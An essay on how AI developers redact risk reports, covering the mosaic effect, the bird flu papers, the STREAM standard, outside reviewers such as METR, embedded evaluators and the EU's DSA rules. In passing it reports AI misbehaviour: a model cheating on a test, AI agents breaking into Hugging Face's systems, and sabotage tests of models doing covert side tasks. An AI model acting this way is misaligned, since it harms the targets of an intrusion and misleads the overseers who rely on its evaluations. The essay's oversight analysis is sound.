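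A harder objection is that developers can avoid the questions by disclosing less. Chemical companies must send EPA the information whether or not they can keep it secret, and listed companies must file their important contracts. But a developer that volunteers a risk report can leave the sensitive point out of the draft or give the auditor less access. If the questions were too demanding, reports might have fewer redactions only because developers had left more out.

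The duty would therefore work best where the law already requires disclosure, as it will for the Illinois audits from 2028. A developer there could not avoid a hard question by omitting the subject, because the auditor writes the report. For voluntary reports, an auditor would have to weigh each question against the risk that the developer will share less next time.

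## Hazardous details, the mosaic effect and what a redaction gives away

Harmless pieces of information can reveal something sensitive when combined, which is called the mosaic effect. Intelligence agencies faced this problem long before AI companies did. A developer that must justify its redactions one at a time will struggle with passages that are sensitive only in combination with others. The effect is real, but it is also a convenient excuse for redaction, because nobody can prove that a given fact will never combine with another to reveal something sensitive.

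### From the CIA to the mosaic theory

The U.S. Supreme Court accepted the argument in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). The case arose from a Freedom of Information Act request for the names of the researchers and institutions behind MKULTRA, the CIA's Cold War research on brainwashing and interrogation. The CIA named the institutions that did not object and withheld the names of the others and of the researchers. The Court held that the researchers were "intelligence sources", whom the law allowed the CIA to protect. It also let the CIA withhold the names of the remaining institutions, because an observer who knew about the project and learned where the work took place could often deduce who had done it.

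The Court quoted appeals court opinions going back to 1972, in which judges had reasoned that an item that looks trivial may matter a great deal to someone who knows the wider context. The Court's own example was an obscure Eastern European technical journal. Anyone can subscribe to it, but a foreign government that knew the CIA subscribed would learn what interested the agency. An AI developer's list of hazard tests similarly shows what the company worries about, even if it contains no results.

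The Court also wrote that judges owe the CIA's director great deference because he knows "the whole picture" and they do not. It thought it conceivable that merely explaining why something must stay secret could give a foreign intelligence service valuable information.

David Pozen, then a law student, examined the government's use of the mosaic argument in a 2005 *Yale Law Journal* article. Just Security, a site on national security law, quotes his description of items "individually of limited or no utility" that become significant in combination. Jaffer (2010) writes in *The Mosaic Theory* that the idea is uncontroversial as a description of how information works, but disputed when used to argue for keeping a particular item secret.

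### Three harmless facts

A developer's secrets are spread over system cards (the reports published with new models), risk reports, evaluators' reports, research papers and talks. Different people clear each one for release, and each person may reasonably decide that the one they review is harmless.

Suppose a developer gives every model the same 50 questions about laboratory work. Any model that answers at least a certain number correctly gets the company's strictest biology filter. The developer keeps that number secret, because a person with bad intentions would like to know how capable a model can be and still go on sale without the strictest filter. Over the next year, three facts come out:

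- In the system card for a small model, the developer writes that it answered 31 questions and did not reach the threshold.
- An outside evaluator reports that the next model answered 38 and that the developer turned on the filter because it had reached the threshold.
- At a conference, an employee mentions that the company always sets its thresholds at a multiple of 10 per cent.

The threshold could be any number of questions from 1 to 50. The first fact alone leaves 19 possibilities (32 to 50), the second leaves 38, and the third leaves ten. Together they leave only one possibility, a threshold of 35 questions, or 70 per cent.

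Publishing rounded scores works badly as a defence here. If both documents had given the score only as "30 to 39", the threshold would have to be above 30 and no higher than 39, and 35 is still the only multiple of five in that range. A band of 25 to 49 would leave four candidates (30, 35, 40 and 45), but readers could then no longer tell whether the second model had done better than the first.

Any measure that stops an attacker from deducing the hidden threshold also stops a sceptical reader, who would want the number just as much. Anyone who works out that the threshold is 35 also learns that the small model fell only four questions short, and might ask whether better prompting would have changed the result.

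If a developer redacts a sentence that appeared in an earlier version of a report, anyone who kept that version knows exactly what the developer now considers sensitive. Releasing more text later can also make the remaining redactions easier to guess, because readers have more context. A stand-in name, such as "Model 2" in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, hides the model only until another document gives the same details next to the real name.

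### What a black box reveals

An attacker who wants to know where a weakness is, or what a model can do, can sometimes find out from a redacted report without seeing the hidden text.

A redaction's position and length are both clues to what it hides. For example, an outsider might guess that the redacted appendix in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concerns security because of what surrounds it. In a column where every other entry reads "failed", a short black box probably covers the word "passed".

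The stated reason for a redaction can reveal even more. A developer has little reason to withhold a model's useless answer about a pathogen as a danger to the public, so labeling the redaction "public safety" suggests that the answer was useful. Timing can also reveal information. When an evaluator that usually publishes within a month stays silent for four, the delay leads readers to speculate about what it found. When a redaction is lifted after a security fix, attackers learn that there was a flaw and can look for it in systems without the fix.

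These clues are strongest when a developer is open about everything else. For example, a developer might test whether a model can help with eight stages of a cyberattack and find that it succeeds at only two. If the developer publishes the six failed transcripts to show its work and blacks out the other two, attackers learn which two stages the model can help with.

Some redactions fail because the hidden text is still in the file. Building the public copy from text that never contained the secret is safer than covering the secret up, and someone outside the team that made the cuts should inspect the copy before release.

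### Hiding the signal, and what readers lose

A developer can keep a redaction from revealing a result by treating positive and negative results alike. In the cyberattack example, it would withhold all eight transcripts, for the same reason that an agency must give a Glomar response even when it has no records. Readers would lose six harmless transcripts and could not check whether each failure came from a lack of skill, a refusal to answer, or an overly strict grader.

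Aggregation preserves a little more information. "The model succeeded at two of eight stages" hides which two, but this also keeps a reader from knowing whether they were the easiest stages or the ones that normally stop an attacker. Aggregation also fails when the total is "none of eight" or "eight of eight", because either total reveals every individual result.

A paraphrase such as "the model gave meaningful help at some stages" also hides the count. As with the paraphrased filter finding, a reader cannot tell whether the writer chose vague words to protect the public or the developer.

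The developer and auditor could instead fix the format before testing starts. They might agree that the public version will always give the number of tasks, the number the model completed, the score of a human comparison group, and whether the model reached the threshold. Because they choose what to print before knowing the results, an attacker learns nothing from the choice, and the developer can't drop a category because the result was embarrassing. The main drawback is that a fixed format may not suit unexpected results. METR's time-horizon test of GPT-5.6 Sol became hard to interpret because the model cheated so often, and a form written in advance might have had no space to report that. Every report could include a section for unexpected findings, but a long, mostly blacked-out entry there would again give attackers a clue.

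### The bird flu papers

In 2011, biologists and officials tried to publish a hazardous result with the dangerous details removed. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) reports that H5N1 avian influenza had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it but did not spread between humans. Two teams had found mutations that let the virus pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to model how influenza spreads among people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted his team's paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted his to *Nature*.

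The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises it on research that others could misuse, to review the manuscripts. The board had no legal power over publication. It recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but remove the details someone would need to repeat the experiments or make the viruses another way.

This would have kept the detailed methods out of print, but the papers would still have revealed that the virus could become transmissible between mammals. The board later observed that both teams had used well-known techniques, so a capable laboratory would also have learned from the redacted papers roughly how to start.

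According to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), the journals' editors agreed to consider redaction only if there was a way to give the full results to the people around the world who monitor and study influenza. Health officials in countries where the virus circulates might need to know which mutations to look for in samples from birds. The US government started work on a system of controlled access but four months later still did not have one.

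Export law was part of the difficulty. CTV News' *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study* explains that withholding information for security reasons triggers export controls. If the journals had redacted the papers, those controls would have made it impossible to share the missing data, which the plan depended on.

Meanwhile, pressure to publish in full grew. After a meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication, according to *One Study, Two Paths*. The board met again in late March to consider revised manuscripts. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

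The majority gave three main reasons. The mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so the papers would not allow misuse in the near term. The findings might help officials watch for dangerous strains. Other countries might also cooperate less if the United States seemed to be withholding information useful to public health. The six dissenters had the same Fouchier manuscript and called its data "immediately and directly enabling". Even the majority wanted the paper to leave out any further details that would allow someone to build a deadly airborne virus.

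People involved disagreed about why the board changed its mind. One member, Ken Berns, said that officials "couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international mechanism for sharing the details and no agency was willing to run one. CTV News also reported that one member said the board would have preferred to keep its original advice. Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, alleged in a leaked letter that US officials had picked the agenda and speakers to bring about a reversal, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*. The board did have new evidence, because one of the authors had clarified how the mutated virus affected ferrets. But we can't tell from the vote how many of the 12 would still have chosen redaction if there had been a working channel for sharing the details.

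The case suggests that anyone who cuts hazardous details from an AI report should consider who legitimately needs them and how those people will get them. For example, another developer might need the details to test its own model for the same capability, and a vaccine laboratory might need to know which steps a model makes easier.

### Biological and cyber findings in AI reports

According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025), several AI developers share many details of their evaluations with particular outside bodies, such as national AI safety institutes. These developers therefore already have part of what the influenza researchers lacked.

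*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) found that developers often leave basic methods out of their public model reports. Some publish results from private tests with little documentation, or alter a public test without clearly explaining the changes. Others have claimed that a model scored above the human average without defining how expert the humans were. Very little of this missing information is hazardous. Knowing the qualifications of a comparison group, for example, would not help anyone make a weapon. Many of the gaps in published biology results therefore cannot be justified on grounds of hazard.

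STREAM is a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues wrote to close such gaps, with advice from 23 experts in government, AI companies, universities and civil society. Its first version has 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. A developer should state, for example, how many questions the test contained, who wrote the answer key, which version of the model was tested, whether safeguards were active, and how well people did on the same test. A reviewer scores each criterion as one point, half a point or zero.

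The standard requires a developer to print at least one sample question and answer, but lets it black out major parts if enough remains to show how complex the task is. In an invented sample, McCaslin and colleagues hide the pathogen, the characteristic that the question is about and the whole protocol. They leave the structure of the question, the approximate length of each missing part, and a statement that the question was of about average difficulty. A reader can see that the test demands long, practical answers instead of trivia. An attacker also learns the lengths, but knowing that "about 600 words" of protocol are missing is of little use.

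If even this would reveal too much, the developer can omit the detail and still get full credit, as long as it has given the information to an independent party, such as a government institute, and that party confirms this in the report.

Developers following STREAM would also publish the kind of threshold that the company in the 50-question example kept secret. For full credit, they must state which scores would suggest that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether they chose those scores before the test. In another invented example, a score below 60 per cent is strong evidence that a model lacks the capability, and a higher score means more testing is needed. McCaslin and colleagues argue that test scores mean little to readers without this information.

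A developer must also put all the information in one document, and gets no credit for details published elsewhere. This saves an attacker some searching, but it also lets the people who clear the report see most of the pieces together, so they can notice a revealing combination before it is public.

STREAM measures only how well a developer describes its tests, so a complete description of a bad test could score highly. The first version does not fully cover expert attempts to extract dangerous help from a model, or studies of how much a model helps people with a task. There is little evidence yet on whether STREAM has changed what developers publish, because *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* compares it with three reports from spring 2025, which predate the standard.

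McCaslin and colleagues think others could easily extend the standard to cybersecurity. But cyber findings differ because engineers can fix a software flaw, while a protocol for growing a pathogen stays dangerous. Even when a developer reports a fix, the public may get only a summary, as with the 2026 review of OpenAI's monitoring system. Anthropic plans to share its work on the most worrying biological threats with policymakers, so the public probably won't get to read it.

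### Limits on the mosaic argument

The obvious objection to the mosaic argument is that it can justify withholding anything, because any fact might combine with another and the person making the argument does not have to identify the other fact. In an interview with Defense Media Network, the freedom-of-information scholar Charles Davis contended that the theory is so ambiguous that the US government can use it to block the release of almost any material it calls dangerous. WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts* presented Pozen's similar argument that the theory is by nature especially prone to abuse.

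The use of the mosaic argument after the attacks of September 2001 gave critics more reason to worry. Just Security reports that the government increasingly relied on it to resist information requests that touched on national security. In one case, civil liberties groups asked for the names of people detained after the attacks, and a trial judge ordered the government to release the names. The appeals court reversed the order in an opinion by Judge Sentelle, accepting that a full list might help terrorists work out how the investigation was going. Judge Tatel dissented.

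Justice Thurgood Marshall had seen the danger in *Sims*. He agreed that the CIA should win, but pointed out that it could have relied on the exemption for classified documents, under which a court would have checked whether the secrecy was proper. He argued that the Court had helped the agency avoid that check by reading "intelligence source" so broadly. Marshall accepted that the CIA could withhold information that would lead to a confidential source, but he objected to the range of secrets the Court protected and the lack of review of the agency's claims.

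NSABB's draft report of November 2012 offers some limits on what to withhold. The board listed four attributes that might justify restricting the communication of H5N1 research:

- the work produces a strain that could cause substantial harm
- the harm could come soon
- countermeasures are missing or inadequate
- misuse would take little or no additional information, and only skills and materials that are easy to obtain

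The board did not require all four attributes, and thought that one could sometimes be decisive. It wrote the list for influenza, but the list adapts fairly well to AI findings. The fourth attribute is particularly useful against vague mosaic claims, because a fragment that is dangerous only in combination needs additional information. A developer that wants to withhold such a fragment should therefore have to show that the other pieces are already public or easy to find.

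An auditor could ask the developer to name those pieces and write out the deduction, privately if necessary. In the 50-question example, this would take three lines. If the developer can't do it, the auditor has only the developer's guess to weigh against the reader's need for the passage. Judges deferred to the CIA's director because he could see the whole picture, but a developer usually can't see what its rivals and their evaluators are about to publish, and it has a commercial interest in secrecy.

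The auditor should then ask what someone could do with the secret once they had deduced it. Knowing that a threshold is 35 questions out of 50 would not help anyone grow a pathogen. At most, an attacker would learn which of the company's models to try first, and could learn much the same by trying them all. Readers would learn how close the small model came to needing the strictest filter. By NSABB's criteria, the developer should probably have published the threshold from the start.

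## Outside reviewers who read the full report

A developer often can't explain publicly why a passage is sensitive without giving it away, but it can show the passage to an external reviewer who promises to keep it secret. The reviewer compares the unredacted and public versions of the report, then publishes a signed judgment of the redactions without revealing what they cover. This statement is called an attestation.

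A reviewer who has both the full and redacted reports can use software to list every difference between them, so unmarked redactions are as easy to find as marked ones. The reviewer then checks each hidden passage against the stated reason for redacting it and considers whether a careful reader who saw it would think differently about the report's conclusion. Reporting that judgment is harder, because the explanation can reveal the redacted information. The developer therefore usually reads the reviewer's draft before publication, which also gives it a chance to dispute the judgment.

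The log for the invented filter report had three entries: the name of the leaky feature (R1), the number of customers who could use it (R2), and how often staff checked those customers' accounts (R3). A reviewer might write:

> I compared the two versions and found three redactions, all marked. The reason given for each one matches the redacted text. R1 and R2 don't affect the conclusion. I agree that the safeguards are adequate, but only because of what R3 covers, and I think the developer could have said more about it.

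An attacker learns nothing useful from this. The reader learns that there is no fourth cut and that the favourable conclusion depends on R3, but still has to trust the reviewer that staff check often enough. Each sentence makes a separate claim, so it matters which ones a real reviewer leaves out. A reviewer who wrote only "The redactions are appropriate", for instance, would not have ruled out unmarked cuts.

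### Anthropic's rules for reviewers

In section 3.6 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic lists what an external reviewer should cover. Besides judging the report's evidence and reasoning, the reviewer comments on four aspects of the redactions:

- scope, meaning their general nature and extent
- justification, meaning whether the reviewer agrees with the reasons Anthropic has given in public
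- balancing, meaning whether they fairly weigh Anthropic's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency
- materiality, meaning whether any of them bears on one of the reviewer's substantive disagreements with the report

The last topic covers only redactions that were material to a reviewer's disagreements. A reviewer who agreed with the whole report could therefore truthfully answer that no redaction was material, even if the agreement depended on redacted text. In the filter example, R3 would not count as material. Asking whether any redaction was material to the reviewer's agreement would close this gap.

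The reviewer sees nearly everything in the report. Anthropic promises to withhold only what the law forbids it to share or what it must keep back to preserve its legal rights, and not to withhold a passage merely because it is sensitive or might leak. Since July 2026 it has also been able to divide a report among several reviewers, as long as each section goes to at least one. This lets a biologist review the biology sections, but it could also mean that no outsider reads the whole argument.

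A full review is mandatory only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted".

Anthropic will call a model highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version can't properly judge whether they agree with it. The chief executive, the board, the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that helps oversee the company) can each decide that a report is significantly redacted. Nobody outside Anthropic's governance decides either question, although the 200 or more employees who receive the unredacted version can complain if they think the public one is significantly redacted.

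Under these conditions, Anthropic could black out most of a report on a model just below the threshold without having to seek a review. The main safeguard is the Trust, which since April 2026 has been able to request a review of any report, although the result may be private. Anthropic also says it will work towards regular public reviews, which it calls an experiment. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, welcomed the risk reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* but noted that they still largely rely on self-reporting.

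Reviewers must have experience with tests for dangerous capabilities and no financial interest in Anthropic. Neither the individual reviewers nor their superiors may have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Anthropic also looks for reviewers with a reason to be candid, which excludes a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. A firm that earned half its income from AI developers would meet that condition. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewers.

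Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks the reviewers to publish within 30 days. The chief executive has normally approved the report by then, so the review will usually come too late to affect that decision. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and says it may require this later.

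### The 2025 pilot

METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, which predates these rules, covered the same four topics. METR attested that Anthropic had marked every redaction in place, explaining that this gives the public some assurance that the cuts do not affect other parts of the text. METR thought that in each case publishing the redacted material would have added little to transparency or safety, or even done harm.

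METR counted two redactions as material, the compute estimate and the details about Opus 4.1, even though the redacted information supported points on which METR agreed with Anthropic. This went further than the policy's definition of materiality now requires.

An attestation of this kind covers how the public text relates to the hidden text, which may itself be wrong. METR asked how Anthropic had calculated the growth in effective compute and received some of the method, but could not directly verify the estimate. Readers therefore know that a figure exists, that METR found it relevant and that the reason for hiding it was genuine, but neither they nor METR know whether the figure is right.

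METR's follow-up questions probably helped readers more than the comparison of the redacted and unredacted versions. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not pressured the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. Anthropic first answered that there had been a negligible amount of this pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Comparing the two versions could not have revealed this mistake, because both contained it.

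METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to look for inconsistencies. It had completed only one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial conflict. One interview is weak evidence, but METR disclosed the number, so readers can take that into account.

### Two reviews in 2026

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and assessed the redactions in more detail. Anthropic had made five, each with a footnote. It said four protected intellectual property, but METR found that one of those contained commercially sensitive information and no intellectual property. Anthropic attributed the fifth to public safety, which METR thought would be better described as "public safety and operational security". METR agreed with all five redactions, but said Anthropic could have published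 some of the information in one of them with little downside.

These are small corrections, but only someone who had read the hidden text could have made them. They also show that METR checked the labels individually.

METR was equally open about evidence it received outside the report. Anthropic had reported how well Opus 4.6 performed on a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, but it privately told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably did worse than reported. METR published this, adding that it was slightly less worried about the score and slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. METR also dropped or softened some objections because of Anthropic's private answers, and marked in its review where it had done so. It did not assess whether Anthropic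 should have included each answer in the report, so information that was never counted as a redaction can still support a reviewer's conclusion.

Anthropic revised its report while METR was still reviewing it, so METR removed two significant and six minor issues from its second review. METR published both reviews and advised readers to rely on the first, which covers the report as Anthropic originally sent it. If METR had published only the second, readers would have seen a sound report with fewer complaints and would not have learned how good Anthropic's work was before an outsider saw it. The process took three weeks from first draft to finished reviews, within Anthropic's 30-day target.

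METR's May 2026 review of the section on automated research also came in two versions. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not the evidence for it. It objected that Anthropic relied on a staff survey with too few participants and coarse answer options, and that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion without two later pieces of evidence, its own tests and the absence of any public report of the model automating a field.

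None of these objections was about redaction. A reviewer hired only to check the redactions would have had no reason to raise them, and might have certified a report whose argument did not support its conclusion. The May review is also the best evidence that METR will publish an unfavourable judgment about a company it depends on for access.

### One report on four companies

METR's attestation in the Frontier Risk Report, also published in May 2026, is weaker than its 2025 one. METR noted only the redactions it considered highly relevant to risk, so readers can't assume an unmarked page is complete, as they can with the 2025 report.

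In other respects the readers of the Frontier Risk Report were better protected, because no company could veto it. METR also examined the companies themselves, whereas a reviewer of a risk report starts from a document that the developer wrote. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) draws on the Frontier Risk Report to argue that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. Its examples are whether the company's monitors cover every deployment and how staff respond when a model behaves worryingly. A reviewer cannot learn either of these by comparing the full and redacted versions of a report.

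### How much a reviewer's silence is worth

In the earlier worked example, a black box had a 25 per cent chance of hiding something damaging. Suppose a reviewer reads under the boxes and objects to 80 per cent of the damaging cuts. Reviewers also make mistakes and have their own views about secrecy, so suppose this one objects to 5 per cent of the harmless cuts too. If the reviewer doesn't object to a particular box, the chance that it hides something damaging is

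(0.25 × 0.20) / (0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.95) = 0.05 / 0.7625 = about 7 per cent.

Of 400 such boxes, 100 are damaging and 300 are harmless. The reviewer objects to 80 of the damaging boxes and 15 of the harmless ones, so an objection raises the probability that a box is damaging to 84 per cent. Of the 305 boxes that pass without objection, 20 are damaging.

The result depends mostly on how often the reviewer objects, in public, to a damaging cut. The table keeps the other numbers the same.

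| Share of damaging cuts that draw a public objection | Chance a box is damaging if the reviewer is silent | Chance it is damaging if the reviewer objects |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7% | 84% |
| 50% | 15% | 77% |
| 20% | 22% | 57% |
| 5% | 25% | 25% |

In the last row, the reviewer objects to damaging and harmless cuts equally often, so readers learn nothing from whether the reviewer objects. The first column depends on whether the reviewer notices the problem, is willing to complain, and can get the complaint published. Even a brilliant reviewer therefore belongs near the bottom of the table if the developer can silence them.

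A long run of approvals should make readers a little uneasy. Suppose a report has 20 boxes, each with a 25 per cent chance of being damaging. A reviewer from the top row would object to about five on average, and would approve all 20 in fewer than one report in 200. A reviewer from the 20 per cent row would approve all 20 in about one report in six. Readers who see unqualified approval of all 20 should therefore suspect that the reviewer is lenient or that the 25 per cent estimate was too high, though they can't tell which from the approval alone. A few specific complaints, like METR's about Anthropic's labels, make the approval of the other cuts more convincing.

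### Pressure on the reviewer

Developers usually choose their reviewers. Suppose half of the qualified candidates would object to 80 per cent of damaging cuts and the other half to 20 per cent. If the reviewer were picked at random, readers could expect objections to half of the damaging cuts, and a cut that drew no objection would still have a 15 per cent chance of being damaging. If the developer always picked a lenient reviewer, that chance would be 22 per cent. Readers can't see how the developer chose, so having a body like Anthropic's Trust approve the reviewer is useful to the extent that it would turn down a lenient candidate.

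Payment adds to the problem. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic would pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators in the company, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's policy bars external reviewers with a financial interest in the company, but leaves unclear whether a fee counts as one.

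Even unpaid reviewers need the developer's cooperation for future reviews. After AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, METR and Redwood Research investigated and wrote a report. OpenAI removed non-public information from it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the work was planned for two days but took six, over three visits. The researchers had noticed gaps in the data, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit.

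They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI's feedback. They said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, but acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. OpenAI would not have needed to threaten anyone to have this influence. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

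The third pressure is the duty of confidentiality. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers must not disclose details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. A reviewer whose objection depends on one of these details can't fully explain it in public. Suppose they think a new model is so much larger than the old one that tests of the old one are poor evidence. They could write that they disagree for reasons covered by a particular redaction. If the developer replied that it had considered the point and was satisfied, readers would have no way to tell who was right. In March 2026, METR reworded one minor objection because it would have revealed too much about how scale and training had changed between two models. METR told readers about the change and judged that it didn't affect any major conclusion.

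Anthropic also had a general right to veto that March review, although the contract mainly allowed it to redact. METR wants future agreements to drop the veto. For this review, METR had permission to say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. This protection is easy to provide and partly solves the problem of missing reports, since readers who know that a review has begun can ask what happened to it. A developer could still use the threat of a veto to soften a review that it eventually allows to be published.

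### What embedded evaluators may publish

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for an extended period, with nearly the access of an employee, and doesn't have to wait for the developer to write a report. In September, Dario Amodei called for publication "without editorial control", and within days OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". It is unclear from either phrase who may remove evidence from a report.

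According to Reuters, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. It reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by firms new to it.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's employee-like access. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants outsiders to see the material and share evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. NDTV reported that Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. The table compares these tiers with the practice OpenAI described to Reuters.

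| | Access | Can the company refuse publication? | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Yes | Anthropic must approve the text |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information | No | Anthropic can require them, and the evaluator can challenge them in public |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Similar to an employee's | No | Similar to the second tier |
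| OpenAI | Agreed before testing starts | OpenAI says it does not seek approval over the full text | OpenAI removes confidential information, and the evaluator can disclose whether major redactions were made |

At the third tier, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. Boero (2026) wrote in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company would be unable to silence the evaluators. That is true of their conclusions, but Anthropic can still remove some of the evidence.

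OpenAI's evaluators appear to have a weaker right. They can disclose that OpenAI made major redactions, but apparently not say whether those redactions were justified. Disclosure alerts readers, but an evaluator's judgment that a redaction is unjustified would also give them a reason to press for the missing text. It is also unclear who decides which redactions are major. AI companies already have contracts with some evaluators that can bar them from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, according to Reuters, which had seen one. What an evaluator can publish under such a contract depends heavily on how it defines "confidential".

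No outside rule fills these gaps. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the leading companies signed in September, calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how evaluators should do it. In a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, evaluators set out minimum conditions, including control over their findings and protection from retaliation. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers should also allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

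The companies have also discussed having their employees watch embedded teams work, and barring evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure would protect trade secrets, but it would make reports like METR's on four companies harder to produce. It would also deprive readers of one of the better checks on overclaiming, since an evaluator who works at two companies may notice one of them redacting what the other publishes.

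For now, the reviewer the public most needs has the weakest publication rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and as a first-tier evaluator it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Some of the details behind that chapter should never be public, so readers depend on SecureBio more than they would depend on METR for a chapter on staff surveys. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication once the review is finished. Until then, readers should check whether the review says if Anthropic changed or withheld any of it.

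## Complete reports held by regulators

An outside reviewer usually reads the full report with the developer's permission. A law can instead entitle a regulator to the full report while the public gets a version with parts removed. The withheld part is a sealed annex, whether it is a separate document or passages blacked out throughout the report.

A regulator that holds the complete report can help readers even if it never publishes anything. A developer has less reason to make an unjustified cut if it expects an official to compare the complete and redacted versions and punish it. In the earlier worked example, a black box had a 25 per cent chance of hiding something damaging. If fear of the regulator led the developer to redact damaging passages no more often than harmless ones, that chance would fall to 10 per cent. Readers can't observe this change, though. Unless a reviewer publishes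 a judgment on particular cuts, they have only a reason to hope that the developer's cuts were justified.

The best working example is the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms. Every year, services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they pose to society, such as the spread of illegal content, and pay an outside firm to audit their compliance. These audits are not about AI models, but the companies, like AI developers, have secrets to protect and reasons to hide bad news.

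### What platforms may remove

Under Article 42 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Transparency reporting obligations*, a platform sends its risk and audit reports to two regulators as soon as the reports are complete. These are the European Commission and the national coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base. The platform must publish the reports within three months of receiving the audit report.

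Article 42(5) of the EU's Digital Services Act lets the provider of a very large online platform or search engine remove information from the public versions of its reports if it considers that publication might disclose confidential information, create significant security vulnerabilities, undermine public security or harm users. The provider must then give the complete reports and a statement of its reasons to the European Commission and to the Digital Services Coordinator in the country where it is established.

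The words "considers" and "might" seem to make the platform's own opinion the test. The European Commission reads the clause much more strictly in its guidance, which it first published on 27 November 2024. Platforms may redact only exceptionally and must justify each redaction separately. They should black text out instead of deleting it, because "silent redactions" would hide from the public whether and where something is missing. Information counts as confidential only if it meets three conditions at once, which the Commission takes from EU case law:

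- only a limited number of people know it
- disclosure could seriously harm the person who provided it or someone else
- the interest at risk objectively deserves protection, after weighing it against the public interest in publication

American law on confidential business information includes the first two conditions but not the third. Suppose the developer in the invented filter report wanted to hide an embarrassing failure rate. The rate might well meet the first two conditions, because few people know it and the company could lose customers if it were published. But a company's interest in hiding a poor safety result from the people it affects hardly deserves protection. The number of vetted customers is a closer case, but the third condition would favour publishing at least a range.

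The Commission also rejects generic or partly substantiated confidentiality claims, and a platform cannot make one for a whole risk report. The Commission may treat a redaction it finds unjustified as an infringement. Fines under the DSA can reach 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

Readers can see that a passage is missing but not why, because the statement of reasons goes only to the regulators. Platforms may also paraphrase confidential text where absolutely necessary, and the Commission does not tell them to mark the paraphrase. The guidance is only the Commission's interpretation, so if a platform insisted that its own opinion was enough under Article 42(5), the EU courts would have to decide.

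### The 2024 and 2025 rounds

*DSA risk assessment reports* (Albert, 2024) describes the first round, in which 19 of the 25 designated services published risk assessments between 22 November and 4 December 2024. TikTok and X blacked out blocks of text, while most of the others published theirs in full, or at least without marked omissions.

Albert gave two possible explanations for this. The platforms may have wanted to show their work, or the reports may have been so vague that they contained little worth redacting. Some platforms may also have cut text without marking it. Albert suggested that the Commission clarify whether any public report differed from the version it held, which it could have done without revealing any secrets.

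Most of these reports were also more than a year old, covering September 2022 to August 2023. The Commission has since made clear that platforms must publish the current year's assessment.

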